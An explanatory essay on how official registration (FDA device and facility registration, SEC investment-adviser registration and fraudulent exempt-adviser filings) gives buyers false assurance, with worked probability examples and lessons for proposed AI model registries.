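# Registration mistaken for a safety check, and what that means for AI model registries

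## What a registration certifies and how it can mislead

A register is an official list of people, firms, products or systems, and registration is entry on that list. Governments register restaurants, drug factories, aircraft and, in a growing number of countries, artificial intelligence systems. In many of these schemes, everyone who submits the form is listed, and no official checks whether the registrant's work is good or safe. Buyers and users may still mistake the entry for a mark of approval. This gives them false assurance, which is more confidence in the registered thing than the checks behind it justify.

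The phrase "FDA registered" is a familiar example. Czopek (2025), in *A product says it's 'FDA approved,' 'FDA registered' or 'FDA certified.'*, a consumer guide for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes a shopper who follows an Instagram advert to a product's website and is relieved to read that the product came from an "FDA registered facility". The phrase means that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, medical devices, food and cosmetics, has paperwork on file from the factory's owner. It does not mean that the agency has approved the factory or its products. NutraIngredients' *FDA reiterates that 'FDA approved' is a bogus phrase in most cases* (2022) points out that the claim is still accurate in the supplement trade, but all food facilities have to register, so every competitor could print the same words.

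Some sellers make false claims about a pharmacy's standing with the FDA, but a true claim of registration could easily give customers the same wrong idea. In the FDA's *OrderlyMeds LLC dba OrderlyMeds* (2026), a warning letter to an online seller of weight-loss drugs, the agency objected to the claim that the drugs came from an "FDA-licensed pharmacy". No such licence exists. The letter was one of 25 to telehealth companies that the agency posted that June. Some of the others had advertised an "FDA-approved pharmacy", according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). But certain pharmacies that mix drugs can choose to register with the agency, so a seller could truthfully call one of them "FDA-registered".

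### From notification to approval

Official statuses differ in what the authority examines and what it can refuse. The lowest is notification, where a firm tells the authority something and carries on. For example, a supplement maker must notify the FDA if its label claims that calcium builds strong bones, but the FDA does not evaluate the claim.

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, defined registration as an arrangement under which people who engage in some activity must enter their names in an official register, and officials cannot turn away anyone willing to do so. Under the Arizona Legislature's *41-3501. Definitions*, the entry may hold a name and address, the place of work, a description of the service and an agent who can accept legal papers, none of which concerns quality. Blaby District Council's *Register a Food Business* tells café owners and caterers in its English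 district that registration is free and that the council cannot refuse them. Trading without registering, however, can bring up to two years in prison.

Under certification, unlike registration, the state tests people against a standard and gives a title to those who pass, but it cannot stop the rest from working. Friedman's example was accountancy. In most American states of his day, anybody could keep books for a fee, but only those who had passed the examination could put "CPA" after their names.

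Licensing requires people to show competence or pass some test before they may work, and anyone who practises without a licence risks a fine or jail. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls licensing a "go or don't go" process because officials decide whether to allow an activity before it begins.

FDA approval applies the same power to a product. Before a new drug goes on sale, agency experts study the manufacturer's laboratory, animal and human trials and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended use. They also assess whether the company can make the drug to federal quality standards. Clearance, the usual route for medical devices of moderate risk, is a little less demanding. The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

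Actual laws don't always follow this ladder. Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR 2025) warns that states sometimes use the name "registration" or "certification" for what is in substance a licence. American mammography clinics must be certified, so their certification works as a licence. Makers of a new infant formula only have to submit a notice 90 days before marketing it, but the FDA reviews that notice for safety and nutrition, can object, and inspects the factories at least once a year. To "register" a pesticide, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examines its ingredients and uses, and assesses the danger to people and wildlife using studies that the company must supply. A single trade can also have two statuses. According to West Suffolk Council's *Register a food business*, a restaurant needs only registration, while a firm that makes sausages for other businesses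 to resell needs approval.

AI registers vary just as much. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the Chinese and British registers and finds that China's works as approval before launch, while in Britain government bodies describe their own systems and no regulator reviews those descriptions.

So it is understandable that people take "registered" to mean "checked", since that is true of pesticides. But they can't tell from the word alone whether a registration involved a check, as a pesticide's does, or not, as with a sandwich shop's.

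Calling a scheme a licence rather than a registration does not guarantee a stricter check. The OECD's *Licensing and Permitting* observes that governments sometimes require licences to collect information or raise revenue, and that the public can expect more from licensing than it can realistically achieve.

### Why governments keep lists of things they have not judged

A register can be useful without any check of quality. Friedman, who distrusted nearly all state control of occupations, still accepted three reasons for having one. A register of shops that sell firearms may help the police, and a register of shops that owe sales tax helps the tax collector. A register can also protect customers against fraud and theft. Friedman gave the example of taxi drivers, who could easily rob a passenger at night. The authority gives each driver a number to display in the cab, so that a victim need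 only remember the number. This works without anyone judging the driver's character beforehand. But Friedman thought that even a bare register had drawbacks, partly because registration tends to grow into certification and then into licensing.

Inspectors also need registers. Haringey Council, in London, cannot refuse a food registration, but a food safety officer visits unannounced after the business registers. The business is therefore on the register before anyone has seen its kitchen. *China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration "Certificates"* (Shaw-Dore, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) explains that officials at American ports match the registration numbers of imported medical devices against the shipment. A wrong number can delay the goods, but the check does not show that they are safe.

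Registration also identifies whom to sue or punish. A company that registers has to name an agent who will accept legal papers. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) give this as their basic example of what registration is for, which is to make the company visible and open to suit. They want national registers of the most capable AI models for similar reasons, so that officials would know which models exist, whom to call in an emergency, and which developers a given rule applies to.

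McKernon and colleagues would keep such a registry separate from any licence, because tests of AI safety are still too immature for a government to enforce standards with confidence. This is a fair argument for starting with a list, but it also means that the list would not show whether a model is safe at a time when the public would most like to know. The drawbacks they discuss are that a registry may leak sensitive information, burden developers and officials with paperwork, and be inaccurate if nobody enforces it. They do not include the risk that people will mistake registration for a finding of safety.

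### Three sources of false assurance

Often nobody has checked a registered business or product. This is true of the Haringey kitchen before its first inspection, and of any product whose maker only had to fill in a form to register.

In other cases officials did check something, but not what people assume. A company needs marketing authorisation from the FDA to sell a new tobacco product in the United States, and the agency can withhold it. A smoker who learns that a brand is "authorised" can correctly infer that the company had to satisfy a government agency. But the agency's standard concerns the health of the whole population, including non-users, and the agency says that authorisation does not make a tobacco product safe. People can extend the trust an official status has earned in one matter to matters the authority never examined, which psychologists call a halo effect. Even very modest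 checks can cause it. The FDA's office in China, for example, checks newly registered device factories by contacting them to confirm their location and contact details.

A good check can also go out of date if the product changes or scientists learn something new about it while the entry stays the same. Under its *Registration Review Process*, the EPA repeats its judgement about the harm from each registered pesticide at least once every 15 years. McKernon and colleagues would have AI developers update their entries twice a year, but only to confirm or correct a description, so a model that nobody had examined would remain unexamined.

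### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show how large the error can get. All the inputs are invented.

Suppose 70% of the AI systems on a market meet some safety standard. If every system must register and nobody checks any of them, a registered system is 70% likely to meet the standard, the same as before the register existed. Registration therefore adds no information about whether a system meets the standard.

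In practice, some developers will not register their systems, and careless developers may be more likely to skip it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 systems are sound, and developers register 95% of the sound systems and 80% of the unsound ones. The registry then lists 665 sound systems and 240 unsound ones, so about 73.5% of its entries are sound, compared with 70% of all systems. Registration is now very slightly informative, but only because developers who are careful about safety also tend to complete their paperwork.

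Suppose a reader assumes that an official examined each application and stopped 90% of the unsound systems. This reader thinks the list contains 24 unsound systems, when it actually contains 240. Given the same 665 sound systems, they believe a registered system is about 96.5% likely to be sound. The actual likelihood is 73.5%, so the false assurance is about 23 percentage points.

In general, if *p* is the share of all systems that are sound, *s* the share of sound systems that register and *u* the share of unsound systems that register, then

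P(sound, given registered) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

How much a reader can learn from an entry depends on the ratio of *s* to *u*. When every system registers, the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from the entry. In the second case, the ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2. The reader who has the imaginary official in mind assumes a ratio of 95 to 8, or nearly 12.

The ratio can also drop below 1. Suppose registration is voluntary and an official-looking status is most useful to developers with little else to recommend them, a pattern economists call adverse selection. If half of the sound systems and 90% of the unsound ones register, the list holds 350 sound systems and 270 unsound ones. Only about 56% of registered systems are then sound, so a buyer who still believes the figure is 96.5% is wrong by 40 points. The buyer would do better to pick at random from the whole market,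 and better still to pick from the unregistered systems, of which 92% are sound.

### What it takes to show harm

To show that a register has harmed someone, an investigator needs evidence not only that the person was mistaken about what registration involved, but also that they based a decision on that mistake and lost something as a result.

A buyer can overestimate the chance that a system is sound without making a different decision or ending up with an unsound system. Imagine a hospital that will buy a system only if it is at least 90% confident that the system is sound. It would decline if it knew the true probability was 73.5%, but it buys because it believes the probability is 96.5%. A hobbyist who requires only 60% confidence would buy either way. Even the hospital still has a 73.5% chance of getting a sound system.

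Enforcement records are weaker evidence of harm than they look. American law treats a drug as misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading "in any particular", so the FDA could write to OrderlyMeds based on its website alone, without finding any customer the site had deceived. The FDA also warns medical device shoppers that sellers may use the words "FDA Registered" to mislead them. Shaw-Dore and colleagues, all agency staff, think buyers are likely to read a registration certificate as proof of review. Their opinion is informed, because they see these certificates in their work, but they don't count the buyers who were misled or estimate their losses.

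Research on AI registers is no more advanced. Pi and colleagues cite earlier work in which openness about algorithms produced unwarranted reassurance and trust. In their own study, they compare how two registers operate but deliberately do not assess whether either is effective.

Misread registers may also harm people who never bought anything. The OECD argues that procedures which create only an appearance of safety soon erode confidence in regulation and institutions. This is plausible, though it would be hard to trace a general loss of trust to one misread register. It is easier to study individual cases, because researchers can survey people about what they think "registered" means and test experimentally whether the word changes what they choose. Measuring buyers' losses is harder, because researchers have to follow the buyers afterwards and work out what they would have done without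 the word.

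## Investment advisers registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission

In the United States, a firm that charges for advice on buying and selling securities, such as shares and bonds, generally has to register. Small firms register with the states, and large ones with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the investment markets. According to testimony published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, more than 15,400 firms are registered with the SEC, with a total of 57 million clients.

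SEC registration falls somewhere between Friedman's bare register, which anyone may join, and a licence. The SEC can refuse an applicant and inspects some firms later, but it registers firms without testing whether they give good advice.

### How a firm registers

The applicant first gets access to an electronic filing system that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, runs for the SEC and the states. The fee is $225 for a firm managing $100 million or more and $40 for one managing less than $25 million, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Form ADV and IARD*.

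The firm then fills in Form ADV. Part 1 is a tick-box and fill-in-the-blank form covering the firm's owners, clients, employees, business practices, affiliations and any disciplinary history. The SEC uses these answers to run its regulatory and examination programmes. Part 2 is a plain-English brochure about the firm's practices, fees and conflicts of interest, which the firm must give to its clients. A firm with retail customers also writes Part 3, a short summary that includes questions a customer might want to ask.

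The firm supplies all of this information itself. After the firm files, the SEC has 45 days to grant the registration or begin proceedings on whether to deny it. According to the SEC's guidance, the agency checks whether the applicant has supplied all the necessary information in proper form. If something is missing or unclear, staff email or phone the firm, and a new 45-day period starts when the firm resubmits. A successful new applicant generally appears on the SEC's public website the next business day. The SEC does not ask for the fingerprints of an adviser's employees.

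In its guidance, the SEC calls registration an "approval process", but it approves only the registration, not the firm or its advice. A customer who reads that phrase could easily miss the difference, though a securities lawyer will know it.

### The examination that individuals take

Whether a firm registers with the SEC or with a state depends mainly on its size. NASAA's *Investment Adviser*, a guide from the association of state and provincial securities regulators, explains that firms managing less than $100 million generally register with the states and those managing more than $110 million with the SEC. Firms near the boundary have some choice. SEC registration therefore generally indicates that a firm manages about $100 million or more, and it is not a higher grade than state registration.

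The SEC registers only firms. States license the "investment adviser representatives" who deal with customers, including those who work for SEC-registered firms. Most states that do so require them to pass the Series 65 examination or an equivalent, and other requirements can include a background check. The examination covers state law, ethics and the general principles of investing. NASAA calls it rigorous, but it is meant to show basic knowledge, so passing it is no evidence that someone picks investments well.

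State rules have gaps too. People with certain professional qualifications can skip the examination, and some states also waive it for people with long experience. But states can require more of firms at the outset than the SEC does, such as a minimum net worth, a surety bond (a third party's guarantee to pay if the firm defaults on its obligations) or a review of the firm's client contracts.

An adviser at an SEC-registered firm has probably passed an exam, but a state required it, and the firm's federal registration is not evidence that the adviser passed. Customers who think "SEC-registered" means "my adviser passed an exam" are making a mistake that becomes dangerous when the firm is fake, because it may have no licensed adviser.

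### What an adviser may say about its status

Congress anticipated some of this confusion in the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Section 208(a) prohibits a registered adviser from stating or implying that the federal government has sponsored, recommended or approved it, or that any agency or official has judged its abilities or qualifications "in any respect". Section 208(b) allows an adviser to say that it is registered, as long as this is true and the adviser does not misrepresent the effect of registration.

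It is illegal for an adviser to call itself "SEC-approved", but "SEC-registered" is normally fine. The rule covers implications as well as outright claims, but it applies only to what the adviser communicates. If a firm truthfully prints "SEC-registered" in small type at the foot of a letter, and a customer concludes that the SEC has vetted the firm, the customer has false assurance but the firm has probably broken no law.

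Section 208(a) is also worded to apply only to registered persons, so it doesn't cover unregistered firms, including any that falsely say they are registered. The SEC's recent cases against sham advisers concern firms that claimed to be exempt from registration. The agency has brought those cases under sections 204(a) and 207 of the same Act, which deal with records and false statements in filings.

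### False filings that made firms look genuine

Some advisers don't have to register. An "exempt reporting adviser" works only for private funds, such as hedge funds and venture capital funds. It files a shortened Form ADV with the SEC for a $150 fee, and its details go on the same public website as those of registered firms. The SEC stresses in an investor alert that these advisers are not registered, that they are not allowed to advise individuals directly, and that the agency does not review their abilities or qualifications.

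Exempt reporting adviser status appealed to people who wanted an official listing. The SEC's *Wisdom Capital Management Group Ltd* (2026) describes one case. In December 2023 a firm of that name filed a Form ADV claiming to be a public company with an office on Wall Street and $10 million under management in two private funds. According to the SEC's complaint, the business that occupied the office had never heard of Wisdom Capital. The SEC found no trace of the company in its public company database or of the funds in anyone else's filings, and the firm did not reply to its request for records. In August 2026 a federal court entered judgment against Wisdom Capital, imposed a penalty of $1,152,316 and barred the firm and its owners from filing as an exempt reporting adviser again.

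In November 2025 the SEC had charged six more firms on similar grounds. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges Six Firms Impersonating as Investment Advisers* (2026) reports that one firm's stated address was a jewellery shop in a strip mall. Two of the firms claimed to be public companies, but again the SEC's database had no record of them. At least two of these cases have ended in judgments. InvestmentNews' *SEC wins judgment barring Bluesky Eagle from Exempt Reporting Adviser Form ADV filings* (2026) reports a $1.18 million fine against one firm, and the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) announces a judgment against another.

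American prosecutors believe that a single group was behind much of this. In an indictment described by the trade publication Opalesque (2026), they accuse a Hong Kong businessman and others of creating at least ten shell companies between early 2023 and early 2025 and filing false adviser forms for them. According to a later Opalesque article, each firm had an impressive address, an invented management team and supposedly between $1 million and $10 million under management. Each also named a separate registered adviser as reporting the same private fund, so that a real firm's registration seemed to support the false one. Opalesque connects the network to an alleged $211 million "ramp-and-dump", a fraud in which promoters talk up a share price and then sell to the people they persuaded to buy.

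The largest batch came in August 2026, when the SEC sued 38 entities in Colorado. The SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) alleges that they listed Colorado addresses where they had no presence, and phone numbers that were disconnected or belonged to unrelated businesses. Many of the forms had nearly identical figures and ownership structures. The defendants named two accounting firms as their funds' auditors, but the SEC could not find either in any public registry of accountants. Some defendants, such as LinkedIn Research Institute Ltd., had names that a hurried reader might connect with a well-known company. At about the same time, the SEC brought a similar case in New York (*Ichcoin Tech Corp*, 2026).

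Some of the websites that promoted these firms displayed fake certificates of SEC registration. The SEC does not issue certificates to advisers, but the identification numbers on these were real, because the filing system had assigned them when the firms submitted their forms. The SEC's alert on false claims of registration repeats its usual advice to check such claims with the search tool on its website. Before the agency took the filings down, someone who searched for the number on a certificate could have found a matching entry on a government site. To recognize the fraud, they would have had to know that an exempt reporting adviser is not a registered one.

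These cases have limits as proof. Wisdom Capital and the two other firms lost by default, meaning they did not defend themselves and no court weighed the evidence at a trial. Investment Executive's *Scammers use false SEC filings to dupe investors* rightly treats the claims against the 38 as allegations. The SEC's announcement does not include the number of investors who lost money after trusting a filing. Even if the $211 million figure is right, some victims may have bought because of a persuasive chat group or a rising share price, without ever looking at a Form ADV.

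The cases are better evidence of what fraudsters expect. Whoever filed these forms went to some trouble to get an entry that had no legal use for a firm with no private fund to advise, most likely because they expected it to impress people. This looks like the adverse selection in the worked example above. A real fund adviser files because the law requires it and gains little from being listed, while a fake one may have almost no other credentials.

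Dealing with false filings after the fact also takes a lot of a regulator's time and resources. A false report costs $150 to file. Bluesky Eagle made its filing in December 2023, and the SEC sued nearly two years later, in November 2025. The SEC (2026) reported 235 standalone enforcement actions for the year to September 2026. If it counted each of the 38 Colorado lawsuits separately, they made up about one in six. During the same year, the agency set up a working group on retail fraud whose targets include false filings.

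### What the answers on the form reveal

Form ADV disclosures can still help predict fraud. In *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, Dimmock and Gerken (2012) followed firms' SEC filings over time to test whether the disclosures could have been used to predict which firms would commit fraud. They found that three kinds of disclosure had significant predictive power: past legal and regulatory violations, conflicts of interest, and the arrangements for monitoring the firm.

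An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases and over 40% of the money lost. Those firms therefore had nearly eight times as many fraud cases per firm as the rest. The predictions were a useful warning, but 71% of the cases occurred at the remaining firms.

Every firm in the study had filed, so investors could not use the fact of filing to tell honest firms from dishonest ones. The useful information was in the differences between firms' answers. Similarly, a specialist might learn something by comparing entries in an AI register, even if a buyer learned nothing from seeing that a model was registered.

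Dimmock and Gerken looked for signs that investors had used the information. Investors who could recognise a risky firm would presumably want something in return for the risk, such as lower fees or better performance, but the study found neither. *Finding Bernie Madoff*, an earlier version of the paper named after the financier whose Ponzi scheme collapsed in 2008, concluded that investors were not making full use of what the forms disclosed. It suggested changes to the SEC's disclosure policy that would make fraud easier to detect at little cost.

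This is indirect evidence about false assurance. Investors may have left the forms unread because they believed the SEC had already screened these firms, but there are simpler explanations. The forms are long, and the prediction comes from a statistical model fitted to thousands of filings, which most investors could not build. Even an investor who read a firm's whole brochure, and knew that the SEC had not screened the firm, might not have known how much weight to give a conflict of interest.

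Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) revisited the question with a new dataset and found that frauds involving the whole firm were harder to predict than frauds by rogue employees, though both were predictable to a significant degree. The method also depends on firms answering more or less truthfully. Unlike an established firm with a bad record, a shell company with an invented management team has no past to disclose, so it may look cleaner on paper than an honest firm that once paid a fine.

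### Whether duties and inspections make registration informative

Customers can have good reasons to prefer a registered adviser, because the SEC does much more than keep a list. A registered adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty, so it must give suitable advice and put their interests ahead of its own. It must also follow rules on matters such as advertising and the custody of client money, and SEC examiners can check whether it does. Many of the rules designed to protect investors don't apply to exempt reporting advisers, although the ban on fraud does.

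Advisers who breach these duties can be penalized. More than a fifth of the SEC's enforcement actions in the year to September 2025 were against investment advisers, according to *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers*, a report by lawyers at Morgan Lewis (Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues, 2026).

SEC examiners reach only a small share of registered advisers in any year. The chart in the agency's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) indicates that it examined about 15% of advisers a year from 2019 and about 14% in the 2024 fiscal year. It expected to examine 12% in 2025 and 11% in 2026. The rate is much higher for broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers, at between 43% and 53% in every year the document covers. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC budget request could make it harder for agency to increase adviser examinations*, the rate for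 advisers was also 11% in 2016, when the register had only about 12,000 firms.

If the SEC chose firms at random, examining 14% a year would leave 47% of them unexamined after five years, and examining 11% would leave 56%. But when it announced its priorities for 2027, the SEC (2026) described a risk-based programme covering more than 34,000 registrants of all kinds. Boujoukos and colleagues expect the largest advisers to keep getting attention, and note that the SEC gives priority to firms it has never examined, especially recently registered ones. An established, mid-sized firm that looks unremarkable could presumably wait much longer than average.

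The examinations may be getting less thorough as well as less frequent. Boujoukos and colleagues expect the SEC to conduct more of them by correspondence, with staff using data to look into a few specific issues without visiting the adviser's office. The SEC counts these in the same statistics as full on-site examinations, so the published rate can hold steady while the examinations cover less.

Staffing is part of the reason. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reports that about 12% of the SEC's staff left through voluntary departure programmes in the 2025 fiscal year. The agency's 2027 budget request would cut funding for examinations again. The lawyer Jessica Magee warns in Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026) that newly registered advisers could wait longer for their first review.

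Examiners usually find deficiencies when they visit. NASAA's *2025 Coordinated Investment Adviser Exams* (2025) covers 1,086 examinations that state regulators carried out between February and July of that year. All the firms had already got through registration, yet examiners recorded 3,402 deficiencies, or about three per examination. In 365 cases, the state was examining the firm for the first time. Many of the deficiency categories, such as books and records or registration fees, sound more like untidiness than dishonesty, and the states may have picked firms they were already worried about.

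A rough calculation shows how much information inspections can add. Suppose that 10% of registered firms are dishonest, that the SEC examines 14% of firms at random each year, and that every examination of a dishonest firm exposes it and removes it from the register. If no other firms join or leave, the dishonest share falls from 10% to 8.7% after one year and to 5.0% after five. If examinations expose only half of the dishonest firms they reach, the share after five years is still 7.2%. A customer who believes that the SEC vetted every applicant and turned away 90% of the dishonest ones would put the share at about 1.1%.

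The calculation leaves out deterrence, which could matter a good deal. Some dishonest advisers may never apply because they fear an examination, and some careless firms may fix problems before one. It also ignores the SEC's ability to target firms it suspects. Both would make registration more useful than these figures imply, though nobody can work out how much more from the examination rate alone.

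SEC registration does carry information, as its defenders say, but most of it comes from the examinations and continuing duties that follow registration. An AI registry with no inspectors and no duties beyond filing would not have this advantage. Even with the SEC, a customer who sees only the word "registered" can't tell a firm that has come through three examinations from one that filed its form two months ago.

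## Medical device makers and the phrase "FDA registered"

Companies that make medical devices for the American market must register with the FDA every year and list what they make. Unlike investment advisers applying to the SEC, they don't have to wait for a decision on their registration. According to the FDA, the resulting entry shows only that a company has given the agency certain information. Whether the agency separately examines the device itself depends mostly on how much harm the device could do.

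### A bedpan and a pacemaker

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, have the least potential for harm. They make up 47% of all devices, and the FDA exempts 95% of them from review before sale, so roughly 45% of all devices are class I products sold without that review. Some class II devices are exempt too. Most of the others need the clearance described earlier, known as 510(k) clearance after the section of the law that requires it. A company with a new type of low- or moderate-risk device can use a route called De Novo classification. Class III devices carry the highest risk and generally need premarket approval, which the FDA describes as a more rigorous review than clearance.

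A bedpan is a class I device, and CHPA's *FAQs About OTC Medical Devices*, an industry association's guide, gives it as an example of an exempt device. Its maker can start selling after registering the factory and listing the bedpan, without submitting anything for clearance. The FDA may not inspect the factory afterwards either. *Medical Devices* (Crosse, 2008), GAO testimony to Congress, reported that the FDA did not routinely inspect factories making class I devices, though it checked some at random and visited makers of medical gloves because the gloves kept leaking.

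A pacemaker is a class III device. Its maker also registers the factory and lists the product, but must apply for premarket approval to sell a new type of pacemaker. According to Crosse, the FDA inspects the factory's methods and controls before it approves the device. Inspectors return 8 to 12 months after approval to look for changes in the design or manufacturing.

Both companies can truthfully say that they are registered with the FDA, although the agency has reviewed only the pacemaker.

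### How accurate the entries are

According to Crosse, the register held more than 23,600 establishments in September 2007. Only 10,600 reported making class II or III devices, so more than half were in the group the FDA did not routinely inspect. Some registrants made no medical devices, or sold none in the United States. The FDA did not routinely verify the information registrants entered.

Inspections of factories that made riskier devices were also behind schedule. The law at the time required the FDA to inspect American makers of class II and III devices every two years. Officials estimated that they inspected American class III factories every three years and class II factories every five. They estimated that they inspected foreign class II factories, which had no legal deadline, every 27 years. China had 675 registered factories in the two classes, and the FDA carried out 64 inspections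 there in six years. At that rate, it would have needed about 63 years to inspect each factory once.

These figures are old, and the FDA has since done something about empty entries. Shaw-Dore and colleagues explain that when the FDA's China office contacts newly registered factories, its staff also check that each factory intends to ship to the United States and that its products legally count as devices. These checks make the list more accurate, but they do not test whether the devices work.

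A company also chooses the category it lists a device under, and it can choose the wrong one. The FDA's *Dr. Joel Kaplan Inc* (2024) is a warning letter to a San Diego maker of sexual health products. The firm had listed an infrared device as a therapeutic heating lamp and a penile extender as a limb brace, a category meant for products like hand splints and elastic stockings. Both categories are exempt from review. But the firm's website promised that a red light wrap would boost testosterone and that the extender would straighten curvature. The FDA decided that neither product fit its category, so the exemptions did not apply.

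The agency had warned the same firm about another product in 2014, and nearly ten years later the agency's records showed that the firm had not addressed the violations. In the meantime, anyone who looked up the firm's listings could have mistaken them for official classifications.

### The rule against implying approval

Under 21 CFR 807.39, a US federal rule dating from 1977, registration "does not in any way denote approval" of an establishment or its products. If a seller creates an impression of official approval because of a registration or registration number, the device is misbranded and illegal to sell. A companion rule, 21 CFR 807.97, covers sellers who present clearance as approval.

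The device rule applies more widely than the equivalent rule for investment advisers, which covers only registered advisers. The FDA can use it against a shop that sells another company's device, because the device itself becomes misbranded. The FDA's *Labeling Requirements* notes that until 1997, American law also stopped companies from mentioning a genuine premarket approval in their labelling or advertising. Makers of approved devices can now advertise the approval, so a careful buyer can compare it with a mere registration.

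Using the words "FDA registered" breaks the rule only if it creates a false impression, which depends on context. The FDA's letter *World Packaging Solutions LLC* (2021) lists the slogan "FDA Registered – NIOSH Tested – CDC Listed" among false or misleading claims about a face mask. (NIOSH is the federal institute that approves respirators, and the CDC is the public health agency it belongs to.) But the seller had also used the word "Approved" and the FDA's logo, so the letter does not settle whether the slogan alone would have been illegal.

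### Certificates that the FDA never issued

Companies can register online themselves, but some hire a consultant to do it. The consultant may then send them a "certificate of FDA registration", although the FDA issues no such certificate. The law firm Mintz (2021) describes typical examples, which carry the manufacturer's name, a description of its devices, the FDA's logo and a makeshift emblem with a bald eagle and an American flag. Their only substantive statement is the date of registration, signed by whoever filled in the form.

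Shaw-Dore and colleagues acknowledge that some consultants issue these certificates as a kind of receipt. But anyone can look up a registration on the FDA's website, and the agency concluded that the certificates had no apparent purpose except to imply approval or some other official evaluation.

They became more common in 2020, when the pandemic drew many new companies into selling masks and other protective equipment. According to Mintz, some of the masks, including face masks for general use, did not need clearance or approval. Others needed it but had not received it. A certificate of registration could look the same in both cases.

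The FDA's *maskshell.com* (2021) describes a website that displayed a registration certificate with the FDA's logo beside each of the three masks it offered. The masks came from three Chinese manufacturers, and none of the masks had the clearance or approval that the FDA said they needed. The site also displayed screenshots from the FDA's registration database. Two of the certificates carried disclaimers, which included a statement that they did not denote FDA endorsement and a quotation from 21 CFR 807.39. The FDA decided that the disclaimers did not undo the misleading impression, because shoppers could easily overlook the small print.

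In *Mask Supply Store* (2021), the FDA objected to a shop that presented a private registration certificate as an "FDA Certificate" and described a mask as "FDA Approved".

In March 2021 the FDA asked 25 companies, 16 in China and the rest in the United States, to stop issuing registration certificates. Walsh (2021) wrote in *FDA Warns Against Use of Registration Certificates*, a post on a blog for food and drug lawyers, that it was unclear whether the agency would act against companies that refused, or on what grounds. The misbranding rule covers devices, and a consultant who issues certificates might not sell any devices.

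The FDA was still finding certificates on sellers' websites that summer. In *Fixture Display LLC* (2021), a letter from late June, the FDA objected to one displayed beside a KN95 mask. The seller may have kept displaying an old certificate, so the letter doesn't prove that the issuers had ignored the request.

### Tests for the coronavirus

Sellers of coronavirus tests also misused an official list. According to the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy's *Preliminary Findings of the Subcommittee's Coronavirus Antibody Testing Investigation* (2020), a memo by Democratic staff, the FDA did not review any rapid antibody tests before they went on the market. The agency kept a list of companies that had notified it about their tests, and Stephen Hahn, then the FDA's commissioner, complained in a statement carried by Gizmodo that some developers had misused the list to claim that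 their tests were approved. The FDA changed its website to make clearer which tests it had authorized.

A Californian company, Wellness Matrix Group, offered a home coronavirus test for $49.95 when the FDA had authorized none. NPR's *California Company Under Scrutiny For 'At-Home' Coronavirus Test Claims* (2020) reported that as journalists and congressional investigators began asking questions, the wording of a graphic on the company's websites changed from FDA "approved" to FDA "registered". One of the sites also displayed an FDA registration form for a test made by a Utah company, which said it had no connection with Wellness Matrix.

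Several customers told NPR that they had paid and received nothing. One couple, who had spent $333.70 on six tests, ordered at about the time the site was claiming approval, so their loss is poor evidence that the word "registered" deceives people. The edit is more revealing, because someone at the company apparently thought "registered" was safer to say than "approved" and would still help sell the test.

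### Warnings and prosecutions

Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) reports a search of the FDA's warning letters that found 13 since 2017 citing the rule on registration. Twelve concerned masks or antibody tests during the pandemic, which leaves only one about anything else in nearly six years. Four letters cited the companion rule on clearance, and many of the claims at issue were simple violations, such as calling a cleared device "FDA approved" or listing clearances under the heading "FDA Approvals".

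In one case the FDA cited both rules. The company was selling an exempt device for a use that required De Novo authorization. It claimed that the device had clearance and linked to its genuine FDA registration and listing on a government website, but these covered only the exempt version.

The small number of letters could mean that violations are rare, or that the FDA seldom looks for them. Walsh's account supports the second explanation. She writes that even before the pandemic, device companies misused the FDA's logo so widely that the agency issued a formal policy on it.

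The FDA's warning letter gave maskshell.com 15 working days to explain how it would fix the violations, but the letter was not a penalty. Patricia Zettler, a law professor and former FDA lawyer, told NPR that such letters may be less effective against fly-by-night sellers than against established companies that expect to deal with the agency again.

The Department of Justice charged a Chinese manufacturer, King Year, with exporting misbranded masks and with a separate felony for filing misleading registration documents with the FDA. Prosecutors alleged that the company had falsely claimed NIOSH approval in a registration document and that its masks filtered less than the promised 95% of particles.

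In another case, the Department of Justice obtained guilty pleas from companies and individuals who, in the spring of 2020, had sold masks falsely labelled as NIOSH-approved. One hospital had paid for hundreds of thousands of them. In April 2025, one company and two of the individuals each received a year's probation and a $9,500 fine. The hospital's purchase shows how costly a false claim about a mask can be, but the sellers had lied about an approval rather than let a buyer misread a registration.

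### What buyers understand

The evidence that buyers misread registration comes mainly from people who advise or regulate them. Lawyers at Mintz had received registration certificates offered as proof that a device had clearance or approval. In AGG's *Not Worth the Paper It's Printed On*, lawyers at another firm recall having to tell clients that the certificates were meaningless. Shaw-Dore and colleagues report that companies regularly passed the certificates along the supply chain, from the manufacturer to the importer. Business buyers, who might know better than a shopper, were therefore also at risk of being misled.

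None of these sources measures how many buyers were confused. A lawyer's clients are also an unusual group, because they had enough doubt, or enough money at stake, to ask for advice. Buyers who trusted a certificate completely would have had no reason to consult one.

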